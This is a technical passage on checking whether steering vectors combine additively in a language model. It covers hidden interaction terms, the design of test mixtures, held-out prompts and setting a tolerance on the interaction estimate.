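A gain can also hide an interaction. Suppose the real effect is S − 0.1S², where S is the summed first-order prediction. A gain of 0.8 fits almost perfectly among mixtures with S close to 2. But two vectors with S = 1 each have separate effects of 0.9 and a joint effect of 1.6, so their interaction is −0.2. The test set must include single vectors as well as mixtures of different sizes to reveal this interaction. Erramilli's Qwen experiment varies the number of active vectors, which partly addresses the problem.

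Pair terms are worth adding when the additive formula's error on new combinations is clearly above the noise and the extra terms repeatedly reduce it. With more than two vectors, the combinations also have to distinguish which pairs interact. If u, v and w are always active together, you can't tell from the data which of the three pairs is interacting, so both the fit and the test should include combinations that leave out one of the three.

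#### Checking on new prompts

The last check uses prompts that weren't used to choose the vectors, the coefficients or the formula. These prompts should come from the setting where the vectors will be used, since interactions can change sign between prompts. If users will choose intermediate strengths, some of the held-out runs should test those strengths. A test between two fitted strengths, like the one at 0.75 in Qwen, doesn't support predictions at twice the highest fitted strength.

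Experimenters should set the tolerance before these runs. If an interaction of up to 0.1 in log-odds would be harmless, an interval from −0.02 to 0.03 supports treating the vectors as additive in the tested range. An interval from −0.4 to 0.5 also contains zero, but it is too wide to support that conclusion, so the experiment needs more prompts.
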